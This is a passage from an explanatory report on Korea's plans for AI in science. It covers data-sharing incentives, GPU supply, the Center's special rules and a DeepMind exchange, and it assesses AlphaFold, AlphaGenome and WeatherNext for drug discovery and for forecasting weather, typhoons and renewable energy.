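Researchers also need a reason to share data, because someone else may publish from a good dataset before they do, and K-Moonshot's productivity target counts highly cited papers. The ministry proposed recognizing data sharing as a research achievement and exploring a platform for trading data. It also wants more projects to have a data management plan, in which researchers state at the start what they will collect and how they will store it. The National Research Foundation, which funds much of Korea's academic research, was to try these plans on some of its projects before other bodies adopted them.

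Recognition would probably lead to more data sharing than data management plans would. A researcher can write a good plan and still leave the files on a laboratory computer, but credit toward promotion would make up for some of the burden of sharing. The draft doesn't specify how much a shared dataset would count compared with a paper.

The ministry was also counting on members of parliament to propose a research data law. Without one, the Center depends largely on the institutes' goodwill and NST's influence over them. The promises 송 reported from the ministry's November seminar suggest that the collection was at an early stage at best.

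### Where would 8,000 GPUs come from?

The ministry promised at least 8,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most large AI models, for AI research in science. That total combines shares of four supplies, and the ministry did not plan to buy all the GPUs for the Center.

| Supply | Planned share for AI in science | GPUs | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
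| Sixth national supercomputer | About 30% of 8,500 | About 2,550 | Running since early November; allocation unclear |
| State purchase of advanced GPUs | 15–20% of the government's part of about 28,000 | At least 3,000 | Unclear |
| University centers for AI in science | All | About 200 | Unclear |
| Systems for biology and materials | All | At least 2,500 | Unclear |
| **Total** | | **About 8,250** | |

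The total exceeds the target of 8,000 GPUs by only 250, and the ministry marked the largest item, the 3,000 from the state purchase, as subject to change. For 3,000 to be 15–20% of the government's part, that part must be between 15,000 and 20,000 GPUs. If the government kept 15,000 and gave science 15% of them, science would get 2,250 and the total would drop to 7,500. Two of the figures are minimums, however, so the final total could be above or below 8,000.

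The number of GPUs is only a rough measure of computing power. A new chip can do several times the work of an older one, and thousands of chips in one machine can train a model that the same number scattered around the country could not. The 200 GPUs for universities come to ten for each of the first 20 centers. Students can learn a lot on ten GPUs, and a research group can use them to adapt a modest model to its own data, but ten are too few to train a large foundation model.

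The supercomputer, Hangang, is the only part of the plan clearly in place. The information institute KISTI started it in early November. 정 reported that it entered the TOP500, the world ranking of supercomputers, in 12th place with a measured speed of 342.6 petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second).

The TOP500 ranking is a limited guide to the machine's AI performance. The test has each machine solve a huge set of linear equations at high numerical precision, while AI training mostly uses lower precision, at which GPUs are much faster. The result also covers the whole machine, but the plan reserves only about 30% of its GPUs for AI in science. It is unclear whether researchers have received that share yet, or how many of the other 5,700 or so GPUs are in place.

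The Center won't own most of this hardware. KISTI runs Hangang, and the institutes have their own processors. The ministry wanted to start by showing what capacity is available and testing shared use, and later build a joint computing center that assigns capacity in real time. Just showing what is available could help, because research groups often buy GPUs for one project and leave them idle between experiments, while a group at another institute waits months for them. For smaller jobs, the ministry also planned to develop a computer that a single laboratory could use to run language models with about 200 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. A group with sensitive data could then use a fairly large model without sending anything outside the laboratory.

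### Working in the same place

A physical Center could make it easier for scientists and AI engineers to talk in person, though the platform could exist entirely online. A biologist often doesn't know what a model could do with her data, and an AI engineer doesn't know which predictions would be useful to a biologist or which measurements to distrust. People usually work this out over many short conversations. The ministry therefore planned open laboratories, a space with robot arms for trying out AI on physical tasks, and unlimited use of the latest language models. The Center would also help visitors from different fields plan joint projects.

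Yoo, however, told science journalists in July that "a research institute is no longer a building." He expects every scientist to have the equivalent of an institute on their desk by 2035, and he thinks AI systems will soon do research and write papers among themselves. If he is right, the online platform will matter more each year and the open laboratories less. But this is a forecast, and the people who have to clean up the institutes' data in 2026 would benefit from sitting near each other.

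The ministry proposed three special rules for the Center, because the institutes' normal rules would make this kind of work difficult.

**Researchers would be able to take an institute's data to the Center** and use them there, after consultation with the National Intelligence Service. The service would be consulted because it is responsible for information security at public bodies, and some institutes work on sensitive subjects such as nuclear technology. The rule could save months if the service agrees once on which kinds of data are safe to move, but the imaginary magnet project would still have to wait if the service reviews every dataset separately. The draft doesn't say which approach the service would take, or whether foreign partners could see the data.

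**Researchers could hold half-time posts** at the Center while keeping a job at an institute. This suits the Center because someone who leaves an institute completely soon loses touch with its experiments and data. It requires changes to the institutes' operating rules and to each institute's own personnel rules, so 23 organizations have to act. By contrast, the ministry barred K-Moonshot's program directors from holding second jobs. The difference is defensible because a director influences which projects get money and a visiting researcher normally doesn't.

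**Pay and hiring would be flexible.** The Center has to compete for AI engineers with companies that pay far more than a public institute. Kim told 정 that he welcomed the pay rise of about 3.9% for the institutes in the 2027 budget proposal, but that one year's rise would not be enough to attract and keep the best people. The institutes also have a retirement age of 61, down from 65 before the financial crisis of the late 1990s. Higher pay at the Center would help with recruitment, but it could cause resentment if people on an institute's payroll earn much less than colleagues doing similar work beside them.

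The ministry also wanted to raise NST's staff limit quickly, since the Center's employees count toward it. It is unclear which of these changes were in force by December. The half-time posts and the data rule matter most for the Center's purpose, and both need the agreement of organizations the Center doesn't control.

### What is DeepMind supposed to do there?

The ministry's April announcement of a researcher exchange gave no numbers, dates or length of stay, and it didn't specify whether DeepMind's researchers would come to Korea, Korean researchers would go to DeepMind, or both. DeepMind's post doesn't mention an exchange at the Center. Hassabis did agree to consider sending ten researchers, but in the talks about Google's AI Campus.

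The ministry listed the testing of AI models and the use of scientific data among the areas of cooperation, and the platform is meant to provide both. A visiting DeepMind researcher could help the Center design fair tests for models in biology or weather, or show its staff how to prepare data for training. Papers often leave out this practical knowledge, and it would stay in Korea after the visitor went home. DeepMind would benefit from learning where its systems fail on Korean data.

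The special rules would help only the Korean side of such an exchange. A researcher at a Korean institute could take a half-time post at the Center and work with DeepMind there without giving up their existing job. The half-time rule doesn't cover DeepMind employees, who would need a separate agreement on pay, access to data and ownership of any results. Korean officials would presumably also want to decide which of the institutes' data a foreign company's employee may see before that person starts work there.

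The timing also made it very unlikely that an exchange could start properly before the autumn. The two sides signed the MOU about three months before the Center was due to get its formal status in August, and DeepMind changed its chief executive that same month. So far the only publicly known contact between the Center and DeepMind seems to be the roundtable after the signing, which Yoo attended.

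Kim's plans for the Center extend beyond a single partner. He described it to 정 as Korea's "strategic window" for working with the rest of the world on AI, with the institutes connected to it like spokes to a hub, and he didn't name DeepMind. He wants the Center to give the institutes advanced models, computing power and contacts with foreign researchers. It could get the models and computing power online from any supplier under an ordinary contract. The contacts are harder to get that way, and they are the main reason for Korea to press DeepMind on the exchange.

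## What can DeepMind's biology models add to Korea's drug research?

K-Moonshot's drug mission aims to make drug development at least ten times faster and produce ten "AI-driven" blockbusters by 2035. A blockbuster is usually a drug that sells more than $1 billion a year. The ministry's February draft doesn't define "AI-driven", so it is unclear how much of the work AI must do for a drug to count.

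The draft divides the mission into design and a "lab-in-the-loop", a self-driving laboratory that feeds its results back to the AI model. The design work includes foundation models that cover many diseases and cell types, and toxicity predictions good enough to replace animal tests. The Korea Research Institute of Bioscience and Biotechnology would automate experiments, pool biomedical data, and work with the national toxicology institute to build a digital platform for safety testing.

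By July the ministry was paying more attention to the later stages of development. 송 (2026), in *과기정통부, 내년 AI 신약 개발에 2500억 투입…개발기간 90% 단축*, reported that the ministry planned to spend about 250 billion won (about $175 million) on AI drug research in 2027, with more work on biological data, toxicity, late-stage trials and autonomous experiments. The headline gave a target of cutting development time by 90%. It is unclear how much of that money is in the budget parliament passed in December.

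### Where do the years go?

The table follows a typical drug from a chosen target, usually a protein involved in a disease, to approval. The first four rows use estimates by Steven Paul and colleagues in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010). The other rows use trial records from 2011 to 2020, which the American industry group BIO and its partners analyzed in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021).

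| Stage | Typical time | Share that move on | What a prediction model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1 year | 80% | Save much of the time |
| Pick the most promising ones | 1.5 years | 75% | Save much of the time |
| Improve them into one candidate | 2 years | 85% | Reduce the number of molecules chemists have to make |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% | Replace some tests, if regulators agree |
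| Phase 1: safety in a few people | 2.3 years | 52% | Remove some toxic candidates beforehand |
| Phase 2: first real test of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% | Save little time, but help choose better targets |
| Phase 3: large trials | 3.3 years | 58% | Help choose patients |
| Review by regulators | 1.3 years | 91% | Save little |

The whole path takes about 16 years. The first three stages, usually called discovery, take 4.5 years, or 28% of that time. Fewer than 8% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market.

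If AI made discovery ten times faster, discovery would take less than six months and the total would fall from 16 years to about 12, so development as a whole would be only 1.3 times faster. In general, if discovery takes a share *p* of the total time, a tenfold gain there makes the whole process 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/10) times faster. Even if discovery took half the total time, the whole process would be only 1.8 times faster.

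A 90% cut would leave 1.6 years for the whole process. Regulators take 1.3 years to review a drug, so the chemistry, animal tests and three phases of trials would have to fit into less than four months. That won't happen for most diseases, however good the models get. If the ministry means only the time needed to find a candidate, a tenfold speedup is ambitious but imaginable.

Clinical trials can go faster than usual. Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine received emergency authorization in the United States 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. The companies overlapped the trial phases, and infections were so common that the main trial produced results within months. A dementia trial can't produce results that quickly because patients decline over years, and it takes that long to see whether a drug slows the decline.

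Developing ten blockbuster drugs looks difficult for the same reason. At the average pace, a drug that entered Phase 1 in January 2026 would reach the market in mid-2036. Ten approvals would also require about 127 drugs to enter Phase 1, and most approved drugs never become blockbusters.

AI may therefore help more by reducing failures than by speeding up research. Phase 2 has the highest failure rate, and drugs usually fail there because they don't help patients enough. If the share of drugs that pass Phase 2 rose from 29% to 58%, the same 127 drugs would produce about 20 approvals instead of 10.

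### What does AlphaFold do?

AlphaFold helps mainly with discovery. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on its surface. Measuring a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, usually within minutes or hours.

The second version, which made the system famous, starts by searching databases for related proteins in other species. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network uses these clues to estimate which parts lie close together, then predicts each atom's position in three dimensions. The system runs the result back through the network several times to refine it.

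In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the backbones of proteins with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms, as John Jumper and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021).

Each prediction comes with two kinds of confidence score:

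- **A score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.** Above 90, the local shape is usually reliable enough to study a drug pocket. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is usually right but the side chains may not be. Below 50, the chain is often floppy and has no fixed shape at all.
- **An expected error for each pair of amino acids.** This shows whether to trust the position of one part of the protein relative to another. Two halves of a protein can each score above 90 while the angle between them is little more than a guess. A chemist who wants a drug to bind where the halves meet should look at this second score first.

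AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, also accepts DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules, which include the active ingredients in most pills. A user enters the protein's sequence and the drug's chemical formula, and the model predicts how they fit together. It starts with the atoms in random positions and adjusts them in steps, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Different starting positions can give different answers, so users usually run the model several times and compare the confidence scores.

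Josh Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on 428 pairs of proteins and small molecules in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024). It placed the small molecule within 2 ångströms of its measured position in about 76% of cases. Vina, a standard docking program, did so in about 52%, even though it started from the protein's measured structure and AlphaFold 3 did not.

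The same paper lists several failures. In about 4% of the cases, the model produced a molecule with the wrong handedness, like a left glove instead of a right one. It sometimes makes atoms overlap or gives a fixed shape to a floppy region. It also tends to predict a single shape for proteins that switch between several. Some proteins are open when empty and close around a drug, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form whether or not a drug was present.

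Later tests suggest that part of AlphaFold 3's success comes from memorising its training data. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) collected 2,600 newer structures and found that accuracy fell sharply for those unlike anything in the training data. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested the problem more directly in a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper. They digitally altered a protein so that its pocket could no longer hold the energy molecule ATP, but AlphaFold 3 still placed ATP there. This is a serious weakness for a mission to develop new kinds of drugs, because the model has the least relevant training data for new targets and new chemistry.

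AlphaFold 3 also predicts where a molecule binds, but not how strongly it binds, whether it reaches the right organ, or whether it damages the liver. Chemists still have to make and test the molecule.

### What do 85,000 users show?

Google DeepMind says AlphaFold has more than 85,000 users in Korea but doesn't explain what counts as a user. That number equals about one in seven of Korea's roughly 600,000 researchers, most of whom work in companies and some of whom design phones and cars. The figure probably includes many students and people who looked up a protein once.

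The number also doesn't measure results. A biologist who briefly checks a structure and a team that designs a drug around one each count once. It would be more useful to know how many Korean groups tested an AlphaFold prediction in the laboratory and how many drug projects changed direction as a result.

### How have AI-designed drugs done in patients?

The best-known example comes from Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong company, and did not depend on a DeepMind partnership. Insilico's software picked a new target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and designed a molecule to block it. The first person received the drug in February 2022, less than 30 months after the project began, according to a book on AI drug development by the lawyer 김. 김 writes that finding a target and a candidate alone usually takes four to six years.

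The drug, rentosertib, then had to go through trials like any other. In June 2025 *Nature Medicine* published the results of a 12-week Phase 2a trial with 71 patients. Those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 milliliters more air on average than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20 milliliters. This is encouraging for a disease that normally only gets worse, but each group had fewer than 20 people and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. By then, more than three years had passed since the first dose, longer than the whole discovery stage had taken.

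Other results from 2025 were mixed. Recursion, an American company that uses AI to search for drugs in images of cells, dropped REC-994 in May after early signs of benefit in a brain blood-vessel disease did not last. In December, Takeda reported success in Phase 3 trials of zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so whether it is an AI drug depends on the definition, a question Korea will also face when it counts its ten AI drugs.

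Madura Jayatunga and colleagues looked at the wider record a year earlier in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). Between 80% and 90% of the drugs passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate, which suggests that AI helps chemists design safer molecules. Only ten drugs had Phase 2 results, and four of them passed. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so it isn't clear that AI has improved the odds at the stage where drugs fail most often.

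Isomorphic Labs has the most direct path from AlphaFold to medicine, but has not yet reported a trial in patients. 유 (2026) reports in *허사비스의 AI 신약 기업 아이소모픽 랩스, 7조 원대 투자 유치…"인체 임상 정조준* that the company raised $5 billion in November 2026, partly to bring its first drugs into trials. It works mainly on cancer and immune diseases and has promising preclinical results. 유 also reports that Hassabis gave up running DeepMind to concentrate on Isomorphic, and warns that many AI drug companies have passed animal tests but then failed in Phase 1 or 2.

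Isomorphic keeps its best tools for itself and its partners, among them Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson. Its newer system, IsoDDE, combines several models to predict how drugs bind and to search very large sets of possible molecules. In February 2026 Isomorphic reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the unfamiliar cases that Škrinjar's group had collected. IsoDDE isn't among the five systems DeepMind named for Korea. Korean scientists are getting good research tools from DeepMind, but Isomorphic, a separate company with no public part in the agreement, does the commercial drug-design work.

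### How does AlphaGenome read DNA?

AlphaGenome could help researchers choose a drug's target, a step that comes before the first row of the table and strongly affects Phase 2 results. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024) that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market if human genetics supported their mechanism. The advantage was larger when researchers were more confident about which gene a DNA variant affected.

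It is often hard to be confident about which gene a disease-linked variant affects. Only about 2% of human DNA contains instructions for proteins, and many variants linked to disease lie in the other 98%, which includes the switches that turn genes on and off. A switch can be hundreds of thousands of letters away from the gene it controls, and often that isn't the nearest gene.

*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes in one million letters of DNA at a time. Its first layers pick out short patterns, such as the places where proteins attach to DNA. The middle layers connect patterns that are far apart, and the last layers produce predictions down to single letters. For human DNA, the model outputs 5,930 tracks, each of which estimates the results of a particular laboratory measurement along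 the sequence. One track might estimate gene activity in liver cells, and another how tightly a nerve cell packs its DNA.

To estimate a mutation's effect, a researcher runs the model once with the normal letter and once with the changed one, then compares the tracks. AlphaGenome matched or beat the best existing models on 25 of 26 tests of this kind, according to Nature Asia's *ゲノミクス:AlphaGenomeはDNA変異の影響を予測する* (2026). The tests compared its predictions with real measurements, such as whether a gene is more or less active in people with a variant. Some of these tasks are hard for all the models, so even the best one may not be right most of the time.

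The developers acknowledge that the model has trouble with switches more than about 100,000 letters from their gene, even though it can take in a longer stretch of DNA. It also has trouble with differences between cell types, and they did not design it to predict traits from one person's whole genome. They also acknowledge that it predicts only molecular effects, so a large predicted change in a gene's activity may make no difference to anyone's health.

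### One wrong letter in DNM1

In September 2026, DeepMind released AlphaGenome Atlas, which contains ready-made predictions for all nine billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome. Each change gets one impact score, which also draws on AlphaMissense, a DeepMind model for mutations that alter proteins. *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Laura Covill's team at the Broad Institute in the United States used the score to find a harmful variant in DNM1, a gene strongly linked to a severe form of epilepsy.

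The variant disturbs splicing, the step after a cell copies a gene into RNA in which it cuts out the stretches between the useful parts and joins the rest. Each stretch to be removed normally ends with the letters AG. If a mutation turns AA into AG seven letters before the real end, the cell has two possible places to cut.

With the normal letter, AlphaGenome might give the correct site a score of 0.95 and the new one 0.02. With the changed letter, the scores might be 0.30 and 0.80. (These numbers and the exact position are invented for the example.) If the cell cuts at the new site, seven extra letters stay in the RNA. Cells read RNA in groups of three letters, so everything after the mistake is misread, and the protein probably doesn't work.

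Covill's team still had to test the variant in the laboratory, where experiments confirmed the faulty splice site. The model picked out one candidate from the very large number of variants in a genome, most of which do nothing.

A finding like this can sometimes lead directly to a drug. Jinkuk Kim, now at KAIST, was part of a Boston team that designed a short synthetic RNA-like molecule to cover a faulty splice site in one girl with Batten disease, a fatal brain disorder. She began treatment in 2018, about a year after the diagnosis, and her seizures became shorter and less frequent, although she died in 2021. Korea therefore has a researcher who has helped turn the discovery of a splicing error into a treatment, and he works at one of the two universities DeepMind named as its first partners. But a drug for a single patient will never be a blockbuster, so it would not count toward the mission's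 target.

### What could Korean genomes add?

DeepMind trained AlphaGenome on only two genomes, the standard human and mouse sequences, according to Kosiorek's *AlphaGenome*, an invited talk at a machine learning conference. The training data included many measurements of what those sequences do, but no information about which variants are common in which population.

Korea10K can provide that for Koreans. 정 (2026), in *AI도 틀린다…표준연, AI 활용 신뢰성 높이는 기술개발 外 [과학게시판]* reported in November that the technical university UNIST and its partners built it from the whole genomes of 10,239 Koreans, along with molecular and health data. Its main use is as a reference, because doctors need to know how many people carry a variant before they attribute a disease to it.

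AlphaGenome might score a variant as harmful in a child in Seoul with severe epilepsy. If 1% of Koreans carry the variant, about 100 of them should be in Korea10K, and a variant that common is very unlikely to cause such a rare disease by itself. A database made mostly from Europeans might not contain it, which would make it look more suspicious than it is. If Korea10K doesn't contain it either, doctors can be about 95% sure that fewer than one in 6,800 copies of that piece of DNA among Koreans carry it. The variant would then remain a possible cause, but its rarity would not prove that it caused the child's epilepsy.

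The molecular data could also help test the model. Researchers could use AlphaGenome to predict which genes are affected by variants that are common in Korea and rare in Europe, then compare the predictions with measurements from Koreans who carry the variants. The model may do just as well on these variants, since the physical rules of gene control are the same everywhere, but it would be better to test this than to assume it. The ministry listed the validation of AI models as an area of cooperation with DeepMind.

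Korea10K is rather small for finding new disease genes. Constantin reports that Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter used the Atlas on more than 54,000 genomes from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and found 22% more links between traits and DNA that doesn't code for proteins. Korea10K has about a fifth as many people, so researchers would miss many weak effects. Hawkes did this without a partnership between governments, and academic researchers in Korea can use the same Atlas free of charge.

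### The AI Bio Innovation Hubs

DeepMind did not name the three AI Bio Innovation Hubs in its post. One is very probably the "AIxBio" hub in Daegu, in southeastern Korea, which specializes in synthetic drugs, which are made chemically rather than grown in living cells. The ministry chose the hub in April, the same month as the MOU, and its opening ceremony was on 12 August.

Kyungpook National University leads the Daegu hub. Its partners are the university's hospital, a regional medical foundation and the start-up Univa. *대구시, AI 합성신약 개발 혁신거점 구축…2030년까지 총 540억원 투입* (윤, 2026) puts the hub's funding at 54 billion won (about $38 million) until 2030. Asia Research News gives a total of 49.1 billion won, perhaps because it counts the partners' contributions differently. The plan includes 48 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, a lab-in-the-loop system, a foundation model for drug design, shared clinical data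 from the hospital and training for 140 people.

Isomorphic's November funding round was about 130 times as large as the hub's five-year budget, so the hub can't compete across the whole field. Data may be a bigger problem for it than computing. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 on 256 older A100 chips, and 48 B300s have roughly the same combined speed on paper. The hub will find it harder to get enough good measurements of which molecules bind, which are toxic and which help patients. The hospital and the automated laboratory can produce these measurements, which DeepMind's models lack.

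The ministry is also paying for laboratories elsewhere under the drug mission. DigitalToday reports that the ministry will spend 49.5 billion won from 2026 to 2028 on six autonomous biology laboratories, one for general use and five for special purposes, an average of about 8 billion won each. The laboratories will help most with the third row of the table, where chemists improve a molecule through many rounds of small changes and tests, because robots can save time by working overnight.

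As of early December, neither side seems to have announced a project that uses AlphaFold or AlphaGenome at any of the hubs. DeepMind isn't among the Daegu hub's listed partners, and the hub plans to build its own model. The two could still work well together. AlphaFold 3 could predict how a molecule sits in its target, and the hub's robots could measure whether it binds. Results from targets unlike those in the training data would be especially useful to both sides.

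Korean drug companies are already adopting AI without waiting for the hubs. *제약·바이오 업계, AI 신약 발굴 역량 강화 '3색 행보'…자체·제휴·매칭* (임, 2026) describes companies that build their own systems, work with foreign biotechnology firms or join government programs. JW Pharmaceutical is building tools for the whole discovery process in-house. The health ministry started a program this year for AI drug design based on protein structures, the kind of work where AlphaFold is most useful. However, the companies can't simply use DeepMind's free models for this, because AlphaGenome's download page on Hugging Face limits it to non-commercial use and AlphaFold 3's model has a similar restriction. The Daegu hub, where a university and a start-up are supposed to share one system, would have to settle how these restrictions apply to it before its first joint experiment.

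## What can DeepMind's forecasting models add on weather, climate and energy?

The evidence on DeepMind's weather models is much better than the evidence on AI-designed drugs, because anyone can check a weather forecast within days. DeepMind's WeatherNext models are among the most accurate in the world. It is less certain how well they predict the summer downpours that cause much of the weather damage in Korea, or which part of the Korean government would use them.

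### Two ways to compute tomorrow's weather

A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, called an analysis. To make it, a weather center divides the air into a grid of boxes and combines its last short forecast with readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations to estimate the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each box. A supercomputer then uses the laws of motion, heat and conservation of mass to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this more than a thousand times to get ten days ahead. Many clouds are smaller than a box, so the model represents them with approximate rules. Halving the width of the boxes takes about eight times as much computing, because there are four times as many columns of air and the time steps have to be half as long.

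A learned model doesn't solve these equations. Its developers train it on decades of past analyses until it can predict the next state of the atmosphere from earlier ones. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, describe a model that works in windows of six hours. If W₁ is the weather in the first window, the probability of a whole 15-day sequence is a product of 60 steps:

P(W₁, …, W₆₀) = P(W₁ | W₀, W₋₁) × P(W₂ | W₁, W₀) × … × P(W₆₀ | W₅₉, W₅₈)

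The model predicts each window from the two before it, then uses that prediction as part of the input for the next. An early mistake therefore affects every later prediction, as in a conventional forecast.

Learned models still depend on the supercomputers. Much of WeatherNext 3's training data came from physics-based models, and each forecast starts from an analysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). WeatherNext 3 also uses the 12 latest hourly satellite images, the newest at least five hours more recent than the analysis. It can therefore issue a forecast every hour instead of every six hours, which gives two to three hours' more warning of rain.

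### Why run the same forecast 64 times?

Small errors in the starting estimate grow, so a single forecast does not show how wrong it might be. Weather centers therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS, varies the starting conditions. WeatherNext adds random noise inside the neural network and produces 64 forecasts of the next 15 days. If 16 of them predict heavy rain in Busan on Friday, the estimated chance is 25%.

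The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better:

CRPS = average |X − y| − ½ × average |X − X′|

Here y is the observed value, and X and X′ are two runs drawn at random. Suppose three runs predict 28, 30 and 32°C and the observed temperature is 31°C. The runs' average error is 1.67 degrees and the average difference between them is 1.78, so the score is 1.67 − 1.78/2 = 0.78. A single forecast of 30°C would score 1. Spread helps only when it reflects real uncertainty, because runs far from the observed value raise the first term.

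### From GraphCast to WeatherNext 3

The early results in the table come from DeepMind's own papers, as summarized in Prism Agenda's *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (2026). The Decoder's *Google Deepmind presents the next generation of weather AI* gives the result for WeatherNext 2, and Google's developer guide lists the specifications.

| Model | Launch | Finest grid | Time step | Runs | Main result |
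|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 2023 | 25 km | 6 hours | 1 | Beat ECMWF's main single forecast on over 90% of 1,380 measures |
| GenCast | 2024 | 25 km | 12 hours | 50 | Beat ENS on 97.2% of 1,320 measures |
| WeatherNext 2 | 2025 | 25 km | 6 hours | 64 | Beat its predecessor on 99.9% of variables and lead times |
| WeatherNext 3 | 2026 | 5 km for temperature and humidity, 10 km for other surface variables | 1 hour | 64 | Error about 5% below WeatherNext 2's in the upper air |

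GraphCast could already produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. Speed matters mostly because it makes large ensembles cheap.

Rasp and colleagues equate a 5% gain to about six extra hours of useful forecast. By comparison, conventional forecasting has improved by about a day per decade, or 2.4 hours a year, and WeatherNext 3 came little more than a year after its predecessor.

ECMWF now runs its own AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, so beating ENS is no longer enough to show that a model is the best. In a live comparison from 1 July to 11 August 2026, WeatherNext 3's upper-air errors were about 10% lower than those of AIFS ENS over the first week of each forecast. That is a clear lead, but the test lasted only six weeks and covered one season.

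The gains are larger near the ground. At airport weather stations left out of the training data, WeatherNext 3's temperature errors were up to 40% lower than those of ENS at short lead times. The developers trained this part of the model on station readings, so it can correct for a valley or a coastline that a coarse grid misses. Apart from those at airports, however, the land stations were mainly in Europe and North America. Korea has several hundred automatic stations, and their records would be useful in a joint project.

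Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) reports rain forecast improvements of up to 60% when measured against a NASA satellite product, 30% against American radar and 10% against rain gauges. The developers also trained the model on the NASA product, so the 60% figure is not independent evidence. The rain gauge figure is the best guide for Korea, but it applies only to the first days of a forecast.

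### Can a learned model predict a record?

AI models may fail on weather unlike any in their training data. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that ECMWF's main physics-based forecast consistently beat GraphCast and two Chinese models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), an earlier study by Olivetti and Messori had found AI models slightly ahead on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind. The two findings are compatible because a decades-long archive contains many days in the top 5% but none hotter than the record.

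Much of the problem seems to come from asking for a single forecast. Suppose the day's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the record is 40°C. A model trained to minimize squared error will predict the average, 39°C, and will miss the new record whenever one is set. An ensemble can put half its runs at 42°C, giving forecasters an estimated 50% chance of a new record.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The AI ensembles were clearly better at forecasting record heat in every region and at every lead time tested, and they missed fewer records. Station readings confirmed the result.

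*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) instead used statistics to convert single forecasts into probabilities before scoring them. After this conversion, GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, gave the most useful information about extremes in most settings, including for rain. This method measures how good a forecast could be after correction, so a model that always predicts heavy rain 30% too low can still score well. A Korean forecaster would have to correct that error before relying on the model.

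The old objection to AI ensembles, then, no longer holds for heat but is still open for heavy rain. Breeze in Busan's *What an Accurate Rainfall Forecast Can Still Miss* (2026) describes research in Korea and Europe in which AI forecasts put the rain in the right place but underestimated its heaviest bursts. In their tests by rain intensity, WeatherNext 3's developers went no higher than 4 millimeters in six hours, because heavier events were too rare to score reliably, and they left extreme rain for later work. Korea issues a heavy rain advisory when it expects 60 millimeters in three hours, an hourly rate 30 times the highest used in those tests.

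WeatherNext 3 also produces some physically impossible patterns. Individual runs can show faint hexagons in the rain, which match the mesh inside the neural network. In the station forecasts, a run may suddenly become warmer or colder worldwide at the boundary between two six-hour windows. Training scores each place and time separately, so the model can score well even if neighboring places don't fit together perfectly. The flaws mostly disappear from medians and probabilities, but they matter more when an engineer feeds a single run into a flood or power grid model.

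### Typhoons and summer downpours

Typhoons are the strongest case for using WeatherNext in Korea. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a version of the model for tropical cyclones, trained on nearly 5,000 historical storms as well as global weather. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track, strength and wind extent were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its average position error at three days was around 100 kilometers. A difference of that size can still determine whether Busan gets a typhoon's strongest winds or only its edge, so the spread of possible tracks is as important as the central one. DeepMind now runs 1,000 scenarios per storm.

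An extra day gives cities time to close underpasses and move people from low ground. But the one-day gain is an average over the world's oceans, and Korea would need results for storms that turn north toward the peninsula. WeatherNext 3 improves track forecasts only slightly, and the range of outcomes it predicts for storm strength and size tends to be too narrow.

Summer downpours are harder to forecast because they can flood one district and leave the next nearly dry. A 10-kilometer grid box averages out much of that difference. Downscaling can help by using a second model to add local detail to a coarse forecast. Lee (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of a 1.5 km CorrDiff Downscaling System*, built such a model for the Korean Peninsula and tested it at 47 stations during a heat wave in July 2026. It was better than AIFS at catching temperatures of 33°C or more, which could make it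 more useful for warnings even though its overall temperature error was higher. The results cover temperature and wind, but not rain.

### How much reserve power could a better solar forecast save?

In the April agreement, Google DeepMind offered to explore using WeatherNext to study extreme weather and to optimize renewable energy on Korea's grid. WeatherNext 3 makes the energy work more practical because it predicts sunlight at the ground, cloud cover, and wind at 100 meters, roughly the height of a turbine.

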